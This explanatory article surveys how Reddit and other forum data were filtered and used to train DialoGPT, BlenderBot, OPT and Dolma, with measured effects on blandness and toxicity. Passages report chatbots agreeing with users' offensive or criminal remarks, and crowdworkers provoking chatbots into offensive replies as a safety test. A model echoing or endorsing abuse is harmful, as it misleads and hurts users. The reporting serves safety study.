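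Bland replies can also score well when judges rate only whether a reply makes sense. The Meena team built a program called GenericBot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. The team therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation. GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT scored 39%.

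### Two remedies in DialoGPT

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft first addressed blandness by filtering the data. They removed a reply if at least 90% of its tri-grams (sequences of three consecutive words) had occurred more than 1,000 times, which affected about 1% of the data.

The reply "I don't know what you mean" has four tri-grams: "I don't know", "don't know what", "know what you" and "what you mean". All four are surely common, so the filter removes it. "I don't know what pan you mean" has five, and the three that contain "pan" are rare. Only 40% are common, so the filter keeps it. One rare tri-gram is enough to keep any reply of fewer than 12 words, because it makes up more than 10% of the tri-grams. Longer replies can contain a rare tri-gram and still be removed. A reply of one or two words has no tri-grams, but DialoGPT's rule about common English words removes "Thanks!" and "Yes."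 anyway.

The LCCC team adopted the same rule, but it cannot solve the problem alone because a few remaining bland replies are enough to outweigh a thousand specific ones.

The second remedy works when the model replies. DialoGPT generates 16 candidates, and a second model, trained backwards, estimates how probable the original message is given each candidate. The system chooses the reply that best predicts its source. Bayes' rule shows why this helps:

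$$P(\text{source}\mid\text{reply})=\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{source})\;P(\text{source})}{P(\text{reply})}$$

The source is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on how likely the reply is after this message, divided by how common it is in general. Suppose that a small collection contains ten versions of tern's question about what to cook first in a new iron pan:

| Reply | Times it answers the pan question | Times it answers anything | Forward probability | Backward probability |
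|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 2 | 500 | 2/10 = 20% | 2/500 = 0.4% |
| "Bacon, the fat seasons it." | 1 | 2 | 1/10 = 10% | 1/2 = 50% |

An ordinary model scores "I don't know" above the reply about bacon. The backward model scores the bacon reply much higher, because someone who sees only that reply can guess that the question was about a pan.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the model to maximise the backward probability, but it soon learned to repeat the user's message word for word, because a copy predicts the message better than any other reply. Choosing among 16 ordinary candidates avoids this, since few of them are copies.

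In a test on 6,000 Reddit messages, reranking made the replies more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 26% to 46%, compared with 63% for real replies. The average reply grew from 12 words to 17, while real replies averaged 13. Overlap with real replies, measured by BLEU on sequences of up to four words, fell from 4.56% to 3.94%.

### Scores above the human level

The best DialoGPT model also scored higher than real people on BLEU in that test, 7.92% to 7.48%. As with the earlier result, this is weak evidence of quality, because BLEU favours average replies. Humans scored higher on NIST, a related measure that gives common phrases less credit, by 4.25 to 3.50. But DialoGPT led on both measures on the other test set.

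On the same test, a DialoGPT model with 345 million parameters did about as well on BLEU when trained from scratch on Reddit alone (4.59%) as when it started from GPT-2, which was pretrained on general web text (4.56%). Starting from GPT-2 helped the smallest model more, raising its NIST score from 1.37 to 2.41.

Human judges then compared replies to 2,000 of the messages, with three judges for each. Asked which reply was more human-like, they chose plain DialoGPT in 45% of judgements and the real person's reply in 50%. With reranking, they chose DialoGPT in 50% and the person in 46%, and they also more often preferred DialoGPT's replies for relevance and informativeness.

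Zhang and colleagues did not expect this. They suspect that many of the real replies were erratic or idiosyncratic, or used internet memes that the judges didn't know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human. So the judges were partly marking replies down for sounding like Reddit. A comment that is funny to the people in a thread can baffle a stranger who sees only the message before it, which suggests that real comments are a poor standard for a chatbot that talks to strangers.

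Giving one good reply is also easier than sustaining a good conversation. The Meena team tested DialoGPT in 300 conversations of at least 14 turns. Judges found 57% of its replies sensible and 39% specific, an average of 48%. On the same average, people scored 86% and Meena 79%. The comparison is a little unfair to DialoGPT, because Microsoft had not released its reranking model and the Meena team had to write its own program for choosing words. Even so, the gap is so wide that "close to human" can describe only DialoGPT's single replies. The Meena team also had the impression that DialoGPT tended to give brief, generic answers, even though Microsoft had removed the blandest replies from the training data.

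### Building conversations out of posts

All these developers kept the structure of Reddit's threads and removed the bad parts. Huryn, Hutsell and Choi (2022), in *Generation of Large-scale Multi-turn Dialogues from Reddit*, instead rearranged posts and comments into new dialogues, because they wanted long conversations between two people, which are rare on Reddit. Speaker 1 says the sentences of a post, in order, and Speaker 2 says pieces of the comments below it.

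The program takes the first sentence of the post and cuts all the comments into segments of up to three sentences. A version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on human chats to judge whether one message naturally follows another, scores each segment and the post's next sentence as possible continuations. If the post's sentence scores highest, the program adds it to Speaker 1's turn. Otherwise, the highest-scoring segment becomes Speaker 2's turn, and the program discards the rest of that comment. It keeps the two best partial dialogues at each step, in case the one that scores best early on turns out worse later. It can also put a reply to the chosen comment before Speaker 1's next sentence, so that Speaker 1 seems to react to Speaker 2.

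Two students checked dialogues from 50 posts and judged whether each message was a normal response to the one before. The simplest version, which matched whole comments to single sentences, got 39% right. Using segments raised this to 51%, keeping two partial dialogues raised it to 67%, and adding the borrowed replies raised it to 75%.

The remaining errors mostly come from the order in which people wrote. In one dialogue, Speaker 1 mourns a dog called Oscar, and Speaker 2 immediately remarks that the death may be harder to bear because it was not natural. The commenter knew this from reading the whole post first, but in the dialogue Speaker 1 doesn't mention that something hit Oscar until the last message.

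The researchers began with 28,686 posts from ten subreddits, including r/Advice, r/books and r/Fitness. They removed posts with many links or with Reddit jargon such as "TL;DR", then dropped dialogues that scored badly for coherence, and ended with 10,098 dialogues and 109,916 messages. Paid raters compared 570 of them with dialogues from three existing datasets, on a scale from −2 to 2 where a positive score favours the Reddit dialogue:

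| Compared with | More engaging? | More natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk (crowdworkers) | +0.49 | −0.21 |
| DailyDialog (scripts for English learners) | +0.77 | −0.03 |
| Topical Chat (crowdworkers with reading material) | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The raters agreed with each other only 31% of the time on engagement and 24% on naturalness, so the smaller differences mean little. Huryn and colleagues also did not train a chatbot on the dialogues, which would be the real test of their value as training data.

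Their method makes usernames useless as labels. Speaker 2's lines might come from a dozen strangers who never replied to each other, and a borrowed reply can attribute another user's words to Speaker 1. A model trained on these dialogues would learn to take turns but could not learn how any one person talks.

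## BlenderBot: 1.5 billion comments, then fine-tuning on small clean sets

Huryn and colleagues tried to build better conversations out of Reddit comments, but Facebook used Reddit only to pretrain BlenderBot. It then fine-tuned the chatbot on fewer than half a million messages that crowdworkers had written in polite two-person chats. The fine-tuning improved the chatbot more than making it three and a half times as large did.

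### What the filters left in

The filtered comments came to 56.8 billion tokens, about 38 per comment. Roller and colleagues wrote that this text had a lot of useful content but also "a lot of noise, even after filtering". The mix of speakers in each thread was part of the problem, but comments that passed every filtering rule could also be insulting or off-topic. A safety classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18.5% of people's replies in a held-out sample of Reddit. At that rate, the training data would contain about 280 million unsafe replies.

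The team fine-tuned the model on four datasets:

- ConvAI2 has 140,000 utterances. It builds on PERSONA-CHAT and focuses on personality.
- Empathetic Dialogues has 50,000. One person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with sympathy.
- Wizard of Wikipedia has 194,000, on 1,250 topics from e-books to toga parties. One speaker can look up passages from Wikipedia.
- Blended Skill Talk has 76,000 and combines the other three skills. One speaker in each pair could use replies suggested by three chatbots, each trained on one of the other datasets.

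The fine-tuning datasets together have 460,000 utterances, or one for every 3,300 Reddit comments. The crowdworkers had explicit instructions not to use toxic language. BlenderBot's personality also comes from these datasets, since the model receives a two-sentence persona written by crowdworkers. The team used Reddit usernames only to remove known bots.

### How much the clean data changed

Before fine-tuning, the 2.7-billion-parameter model had an average perplexity of 13.71 on held-out conversations from the four datasets. Fine-tuning lowered this to 8.98, which makes each correct token about 53% more likely on average. A 9.4-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit alone still had a perplexity of 12.95.

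Some of that gain must come from learning how crowdworkers chat, because the test conversations come from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Comparisons by human raters are better evidence. Crowdworkers talked to each version of BlenderBot for at least 14 turns, starting with "Hi!". Raters then read one of these conversations beside a Meena conversation published by Google, and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. They also compared BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they chose BlenderBot.

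| Version of BlenderBot | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, Reddit only | 53 | 56 | 36 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned | 67 | 66 | 45 |
| 90 million, fine-tuned | 61 | 59 | 42 |

The Reddit-only model's 53 to 47 lead over Meena could easily be due to chance, but the fine-tuned model's 75 to 25 lead could not. Even the 90-million-parameter model beat Meena on engagingness, although Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many.

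BlenderBot's performance depended on a minimum reply length as well as on fine-tuning. The model searches for the most probable reply, which tends to be short, so Roller and colleagues prevented it from ending a reply before 20 tokens. This raised the average length from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 when people talked to each other. Without the minimum, the fine-tuned model only tied with Meena. The Reddit-only model had the minimum and did little better, so neither fine-tuning nor the minimum achieved much alone. People also wrote longer messages to the version with the minimum, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3, which Roller and colleagues interpreted as a sign of interest.

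The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter model on both Reddit and the four datasets, but raters found it less engaging, and the smaller model won 56 to 44 in a direct comparison. Roller and colleagues could not explain this.

The comparison with Meena has weaknesses. Google had removed some toxic conversations from the logs it published, and Meena's partners were Google employees who knew which chatbot they were talking to. The human conversations also came from Google employees. When Roller and colleagues used conversations between crowdworkers instead, BlenderBot beat the people 56 to 44, but the margin was not statistically significant.

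Roller and colleagues did not think that a near tie with people meant they had nearly solved conversation. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot said "Do you have" 110 times, and people said it six times. BlenderBot also tended to claim it had a dog whenever the other person had one. A rater who sees only one short chat will not notice that the chatbot asks everyone about their hobbies.

### Unsafe replies before and after

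Roller and colleagues also measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to Reddit threads and to the friendlier ConvAI2 conversations. They flagged replies with a list of banned words and the safety classifier. The figures are percentages of replies flagged.

| Who replied | Reddit, classifier | Reddit, word list | ConvAI2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5 | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 17.8 | 4.4 | 12.1 |
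| Fine-tuned model | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The Reddit-only model used far fewer banned words than people did, but the classifier flagged its replies nearly as often as theirs, so most of its offensive replies contained no banned word. In ConvAI2 conversations, which are more polite than Reddit threads, the classifier flagged the model about three times as often as it flagged people. Fine-tuning cut the share of the model's replies flagged on Reddit threads by almost half.

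These figures come from the 90-million-parameter model, whose Reddit data was filtered less than the larger models' data. The 2.7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a follow-up from the same Facebook group, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning lowered the flagged share of its replies from 19.3% to 10.0%.

But the improvement disappeared when people tried to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to goad several chatbots into saying something offensive, and used 180 of the resulting dialogues as a test. Judges found 55.0% of the fine-tuned BlenderBot's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the Reddit-only model. Fine-tuning had made the chatbot politer in ordinary conversation, but it could still produce the offensive language it had learned from Reddit.

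### Removing comments or removing authors

If a model retains what it learned in pretraining, the obvious remedy is to clean the pretraining data. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to clean the Reddit comments in two ways. The utterance method removes a training example if the classifier flags either the reply or its context. The author method removes everything an account wrote if the classifier flags more than 12% of its posts.

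Xu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch on each version of the data, and another on all of it. The table gives the percentage of replies to Reddit threads that a classifier flagged. They did not have people talk to these models, so the only evidence about engagingness is indirect, namely perplexity on ConvAI2 and F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the real one.

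| Training data | Data kept | Flagged replies | Flagged after fine-tuning | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 15.9% | – | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Author method | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Utterance method | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 17.2 | 0.154 |

The author method removed more than twice as much data and left almost twice as many unsafe replies. Xu and colleagues conclude that many people who are not usually toxic sometimes write toxic comments, and that these comments are enough to affect the model. After fine-tuning, the two methods differed by 0.4 points, which is well within chance. The researchers did not try combining them.

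Neither method hurt the conversational measures. Discarding 70% of the comments barely changed perplexity and F1 on ConvAI2, so the extra comments added little measurable benefit at this model size. But ConvAI2 tests polite small talk, so it would not show whether the model had lost knowledge of the subjects people discuss on Reddit. A larger model might also have made better use of the discarded data.

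The threshold explains much of the author method's poor result. If an account has eight comments or fewer, a single flagged comment puts it over the limit, because one in eight is 12.5%, and the method deletes all its comments. An account with 200 comments can have 24 flagged and keep all 200, including the flagged ones. The limit also looks strict for Reddit as a whole. In another test in the same paper, a classifier flagged 16.5% of people's replies, so an average author would probably exceed the limit. That would account for the loss of 70% of the data.

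### Judging a comment by its author

The author method is meant to help when a classifier cannot judge a comment alone, which is often. "Nice pan, genius" may be a joke between friends or one of many insults the account posted that day, and the account's other comments help to tell which. This method uses the username label to judge an account's reputation, whereas Google and NVIDIA used it to learn how a person talks.

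The same group returned to the idea two years later. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, how to train a safety classifier on labels from users when half of those users are trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time. These were the classifier's error rates:

| What the researchers removed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
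| Suspicious examples | 19% |
| All data from suspicious users | 23% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious examples from everyone else | 12% |
| Exactly the wrong labels | 8% |

They call removing everything a user wrote "too severe", because even trolls supply some good data. Combining the two kinds of removal worked much better than either alone, which suggests that Xu and colleagues might have got better results had they tried both.

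Ju and colleagues also tried a softer rule that never condemns a whole account. It gives each example x the score

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\alpha\, f(x)+(1-\alpha)\, g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

where f(x) is how trustworthy the example looks by itself, g is the average trustworthiness of the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. The program removes examples that score below a threshold. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and "Nice pan, genius" scores 0.6 by itself. If fern wrote it and her other comments average 0.9, the total is 0.75 and the comment stays. If the author's other comments average 0.2, the total is 0.4 and the comment goes. The rest of that author's comments get their own scores.

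In the troll experiment, this rule had an error rate of 15%. On 527 messages that members of the public sent to BlenderBot 3, the chatbot's successor, it identified low-quality messages better than a classifier that looked at each message separately. The *BlenderBot 3* paper (2022) describes this as an initial result.

No method worked against trolls who wrote only veiled abuse and labelled all of it safe. Training on everything gave an error rate of 21%, while the combination of methods that worked best against the other trolls gave 28%. Reddit comments have no safety labels, so they all enter the training data as if someone had approved them. A Reddit user who persistently writes subtle insults therefore resembles these trolls.

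Second accounts and shared accounts also weaken this method. If someone uses a separate account for abuse, the method removes only that account's comments. When people share an account, one person's insults can get another's harmless comments removed.

### Dialects and the 12% rule

Every filter of this kind depends on its classifier, and classifiers make more mistakes with some people's writing than with others'. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness. It mislabelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. On a second, larger dataset, the false positive rates for the "abusive" label were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

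Much of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. When the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, the share fell to 33.1%.

A filter that removes whole authors would make these errors much more damaging. Suppose two people have each written 50 inoffensive comments, and the classifier wrongly flags 9.0% of such comments in the first person's dialect and 46.3% in the second's. More than six flagged comments would put either person over the 12% limit. If the errors are independent, the first person has about a 16% chance of having all their comments removed, and the second is almost certain to. The filter would thus remove nearly everyone who writes in the second dialect.

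This is an extreme case, because few people write in only one dialect. Among Twitter users who had reported their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors offensive. Xu and colleagues also used a different classifier and did not measure its errors by dialect. But a fixed limit exaggerates any such difference between groups. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English, and argues that the greater harm comes from the neutral-looking threshold people apply to the biased score.

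Newer classifiers still have the problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at distinguishing harmful from harmless messages in pairs that look alike. They also cite an earlier test in which four classifiers correctly passed only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues argue that judging by vocabulary causes systems both to flag harmless speech that contains marked words and to miss harmful speech that doesn't.

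A filter can therefore remove the ordinary conversation of some groups from a training corpus and keep politely worded abuse of them. A chatbot trained on what remains would learn from fewer of those groups' conversations. Xu and colleagues cite research finding that dialogue models already gave more offensive replies to messages in African American English. They also acknowledge that their annotators were all English speakers in the United States, and that a majority vote can miss what offends a minority.

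### Abuse the model has never seen

Xu and colleagues warn that even a model trained on perfectly filtered data may repeat a user's abuse, because it will not have learned how to answer it. Chatbots often copy what the user has just said, since repeating or agreeing with the last message is common in ordinary chat. If someone writes that a stranger is ugly, the chatbot might agree.

People are often abusive to chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person. Crowdworkers who reviewed messages to BlenderBot 3 judged 31% to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those poor-quality messages, or about 13% of all those reviewed, to be rude or inappropriate.

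When crowdworkers provoked chatbots, the chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of inoffensive ones. These rates combine results from different chatbots, ranging from heavily protected ones to one that the researchers had deliberately made hostile, so they do not describe any single model. Xu and colleagues did not run this test on their filtered models. Their warning therefore rests on the known tendency of models to copy and on research about general language models, in which training on cleaned text reduced unprompted toxicity but prompts could still bring it out.

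BlenderBot offers some support for the warning, because its fine-tuning data is so polite. When a user said he went to the park to steal people's things, it answered "That sounds like a lot of fun" and asked about pets. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency to agree in *Just Say No*, using 250 Reddit threads that ended in an offensive comment. Judges found 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, the lowest rate of the four models, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment most often, 26.0% of the time compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. Many of its replies began with phrases like "I know right?"

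Baheti and colleagues also found that people on Reddit agree with offensive comments 42% of the time, but with safe ones only 13% of the time. They suggest that most people reply to an offensive comment only if they share its view. A model trained on these threads learns that agreement is the normal response to an offensive comment, even if the replies are harmless by themselves, such as "Exactly". A filter that checks only replies would keep such an exchange, but the utterance method of Xu and colleagues would remove it because it also checks the context.

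DialoGPT's blocklist shows the limits of filtering by phrase, since the model mostly stopped swearing but still insulted people. Baheti and colleagues found that only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of those by Reddit users.

As an alternative to filtering, Xu and colleagues kept the abusive messages and changed the replies. Where the classifier flagged a message or its reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding, so the model saw abuse paired with a response that someone might want it to give. The first model trained this way, with 400 million parameters, changed the subject so often that its F1 fell to 0.072. After fine-tuning on the four crowdworker datasets mixed with more of these replacement replies, F1 was 0.186, about the same as with filtered data, and the classifier flagged only 0.2%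 of replies to Reddit threads.

In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of acceptable replies to provocation from 55.0% to between 68.3% and 78.3%, depending on how the team trained the model. In human ratings, none of these versions was significantly less engaging than the original BlenderBot. Using a separate classifier to check every message as the chatbot ran worked better. The best classifier, trained on the provocation dialogues themselves, raised the share to 94.4%, also without a significant loss of engagingness.

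More recent chatbots handle hostility much better. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots asked people who had posted toxic comments to reflect on what they had written. About 21% of the conversations included trolling or hostility, such as cursing at the chatbot or trying to make it break its rules. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect, which sometimes made the conversation more constructive.

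## OPT and Dolma: Reddit in general-purpose language models

BlenderBot's pretraining data consisted entirely of Reddit comments. General-purpose language models have to handle law, code and chemistry as well as small talk, so their developers mix Reddit with web pages, books and scientific papers. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report in *Dolma* that commercial developers rarely describe their training data, and that even models anyone can download are often released without it. Two exceptions are Meta, which described the data for its OPT models, and Soldaini's team at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, which published the Dolma corpus.

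### OPT: BlenderBot's comments in a larger mix

Meta released OPT in May 2022 as a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, designed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on about 180 billion tokens of books, news, patents, film subtitles, Wikipedia, web pages and the Reddit corpus that Roller and colleagues had prepared for BlenderBot. They left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts made training unstable in trials with a small model.

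Keeping only the longest chain in each comment tree discarded about two thirds of the Reddit data. BlenderBot's corpus had 56.8 billion tokens, counting each comment once, so a rough estimate is that 19 billion were left, or a tenth of OPT's mix. The rule also favours long exchanges over separate replies. Even if a hundred people each answer a question once, the longest chain under it will probably be a few people arguing about one of the answers.

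The Meta team compared the largest OPT model with BlenderBot and with the Reddit-only model it was fine-tuned from. OPT had no dialogue fine-tuning, and its prompt contained only the conversation and labels for the two speakers. The table gives perplexities on five sets of crowdworkers' conversations. The team adjusted all the perplexities to the same vocabulary, so they differ from the figures Roller and colleagues published.

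| Model | ConvAI2 | Wizard of Wikipedia | Empathetic Dialogues | Blended Skill Talk | Wizard of the Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only, 2.7 billion parameters | 18.9 | 21.0 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| BlenderBot | 10.2 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| OPT, 175 billion parameters | 10.8 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

OPT came close to BlenderBot on the four datasets that BlenderBot had trained on, and beat it on the fifth, which was new to all three models. The ConvAI2 result surprised the team, so they checked for leaked test data, but OPT did equally well on a test set that nobody had published. A general model could therefore predict polite conversation without being trained as a chatbot. The comparison doesn't show whether OPT did well because of the books and web pages it trained on or because of its size, which is 65 times as many parameters as the Reddit-only model.

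Zhang and colleagues suspected that Reddit data explained several differences between OPT and GPT-3. OPT was better at recognising racist and sexist statements, with an F1 of 0.667 against GPT-3's 0.628 when the prompt gave no examples. It also preferred the stereotyped sentence in a pair slightly more often (69.5% against 67.2%) and continued prompts with toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They reasoned that "unmoderated social media" had made OPT familiar with toxic language, and so better at detecting it and more likely to produce it.

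This explanation is plausible, but the OPT team did not test it by training a version without Reddit. They also suspected that the GPT-3 service they used had extra safety controls, which would explain part of the difference in recognising hate speech. "Unmoderated" is also a strange description of Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove comments every day.

In a separate test of chatbot safety, OPT scored 0.567 on the messages classed as unsafe, compared with 0.450 for the Reddit-only model and 0.250 for BlenderBot (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone who builds a chatbot on OPT should first fine-tune it on curated conversations, as Facebook had done with BlenderBot.

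### What Dolma keeps

Dolma has about three trillion tokens. Reddit supplies 89 billion of them by one of the paper's counts and 80 billion by another, which is under 3% either way. The Reddit part runs from December 2005 to March 2023 and contains 377 million posts and comments from the Pushshift archive. Soldaini and colleagues removed:

- comments under 500 characters, posts under 400, and anything over 40,000;
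- comments with a score below 3;
- anything that its author deleted, a moderator removed, or the author labelled "over 18";
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content, including any where more than 10% of posts had an adult tag;
- anything containing an email address, a phone number or an IP address;
- text that was not in English, or that a classifier rated as hateful or obscene;
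- exact duplicates, which include "copypasta", text that users repost as a joke.

Dolma keeps only long comments, whereas dialogue researchers kept short ones. Soldaini and colleagues adapted a pipeline that Henderson and colleagues had written for conversational data, and the original accepted only messages of 9 to 128 characters. The longest message in the older dataset is about a quarter as long as the shortest comment in Dolma, so the two datasets share no comments. Dolma's length rule would exclude every comment in the iron-pan thread and all eight used earlier to test the chatbot filters. The average Reddit document in Dolma has about 236 tokens, compared with 38 for a BlenderBot comment.

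The vote rule is mild. Reddit gives every comment one point for its author's own vote, so a comment with a score of 3 has two more upvotes than downvotes from other readers. Soldaini and colleagues justify the rule with research linking low scores to comments deep in a thread and to emotionally charged discussion. But a comment deep in a thread may score low only because few people scroll that far. The rule therefore also removes much of the back-and-forth between two people, which chatbot developers had wanted most.

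Two of the other rules cover less than they seem to. Dolma excludes a deleted comment only if the archive had recorded the deletion. The search for personal information detects only three kinds of contact detail, so it misses usernames mentioned in comments.

The team also checked whether their toxicity classifier was biased against some varieties of English. They took comments from subreddits devoted to particular countries and found that the share marked toxic differed by less than 5% between any two. This suggests little bias against national varieties if, as the team assumed, people in these subreddits are about equally rude. The check doesn't test for the bias Sap and colleagues found between groups of speakers within one country.

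### Single comments beat whole threads

Soldaini and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a document. They tried three formats, shown here with the iron-pan thread and ignoring the length rule:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Single comments | five documents: the title, A, B, C and D |
| Partial threads | the title as one document, and comments joined into dialogues such as A–B–D |
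| Full thread | one document with the title and all four comments, indented like computer code to show which answers which |

For each format of the Reddit data, Dolma's developers trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and tested it on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. The models trained on single comments did best, and Dolma uses that format. The paper plots the scores over the course of training but doesn't list them in a table.

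Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting hurt the model's performance. The model must learn to predict indentation and speaker turns, which rarely occur in other text. They also suggest that assembled threads bring in short and repeated comments. Comments such as "Thanks!" and "Why?" take up space that longer passages could have filled.

The choice of benchmarks probably mattered as well. The questions concern science, physical common sense, pronouns and short passages. None involves conversation, so they could not measure whether a model had learned from threads how people answer each other. The result therefore supports training a general model on single comments but is weak evidence about chatbots. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a limited set of tasks, and leave better formats for forum text to future work.

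Separating comments from their threads also discards the reply links that drew dialogue researchers to Reddit. A comment such as "Bacon, the fat seasons it" is hard to interpret without the question it answers. The 500-character minimum reduces this loss, because a comment that long usually explains what it is about.

### Votes as quality labels

Dolma uses votes only to remove the worst comments. Other researchers have used them to judge which of two answers is better, which is useful for training a model to prefer helpful replies. But raw scores favour early replies, a problem that also affects the high-scoring comments given to NVIDIA's model.

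Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Washington avoided this problem with a dataset called Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, says it covers 18 domains, such as cooking and legal advice. Each of its 385,000 examples has a post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and two replies. The later reply got more support despite having less time to be seen, so the researchers infer that readers preferred it.

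Suppose that three people answer a question about baking:

| Answer | Posted at | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fern's | 9:00 | 40 |
| moss's | 12:00 | 90 |
| oak's | 15:00 | 30 |

Moss's answer was posted three hours after fern's but scored higher, so the pair goes into the dataset with moss's as the preferred answer. Oak's answer has the lowest score but also had the least time to collect votes, so it may be worse than the others or may only have been posted too late, and no pair containing it qualifies. The documentation, which is also available on DagsHub, contrasts this method with ELI5, an older dataset of Reddit explanations. ELI5 provides scores but doesn't use the posting times, and scores alone are not enough to infer a preference.

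The method corrects for time but not for other advantages. A late comment that gets a few quick votes moves up the page and then collects more because more people see it. Readers also vote for jokes and for opinions they share. Stanford NLP's *SHP* page lists subreddits such as askbaking, askacademia and askdocs, which people mostly visit for advice, and this reduces the problem. But most people who vote on a medical answer cannot check it, so the score partly measures how convincing the answer sounds.

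The design also makes the preferred answer in every pair the later one. Later answers may differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to quality, for example by correcting a previous comment, so a model could learn to favour answers that read like corrections.

The documentation compares SHP with HH-RLHF, a dataset of 91,000 examples in which individual people chose between two replies from a chatbot. People wrote SHP's answers, and its labels record the collective judgement of a forum. HH-RLHF may be better for a developer who wants a chatbot to please the person asking, since a subreddit's favourite answer is the one that most entertained or informed the onlookers. The documentation suggests that the two datasets could complement each other.

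### Popular posts from X as junk

Dolma and SHP treat popularity as a good sign, but Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) treated it as a sign of junk in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They classed a post from X as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement, so a rule like Dolma's minimum score would have removed all of them.

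The researchers took four finished models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on these posts. Each dataset had only about 1.2 million tokens. They then repeated a short round of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024. The last column shows the same model given the instruction tuning but not the posts.

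| Test | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | No posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 93.9 |
| Risk of complying with harmful requests (lower is better) | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 61.4 |

The model trained on junk often answered the science questions without any reasoning. Xing and colleagues call this "thought-skipping" and found it in almost all the failures. Part of the harm came from training on any posts from X, since even the comparison posts lowered the science score by five points.

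The team then tested popularity and length separately. Accuracy on the science questions was 16.6 points lower with junk when only popularity distinguished it from the comparison posts, and 10.0 points lower when only length did. Length mattered more than popularity for long texts and safety. The popularity result casts doubt on using votes as a quality filter, but it doesn't contradict Dolma's rule, because a score of 3 is a very low bar and the junk posts were in the top 3% for engagement. Dolma also excludes short comments.

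The damage was hard to repair. Xing and colleagues gave the junk-trained model ten times as much instruction tuning, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below on long texts. They caution that their findings apply to X and to the models they tested.

### A pinch of 4chan

Earlier the same year, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, which increased the size of the dataset from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained every version twice.

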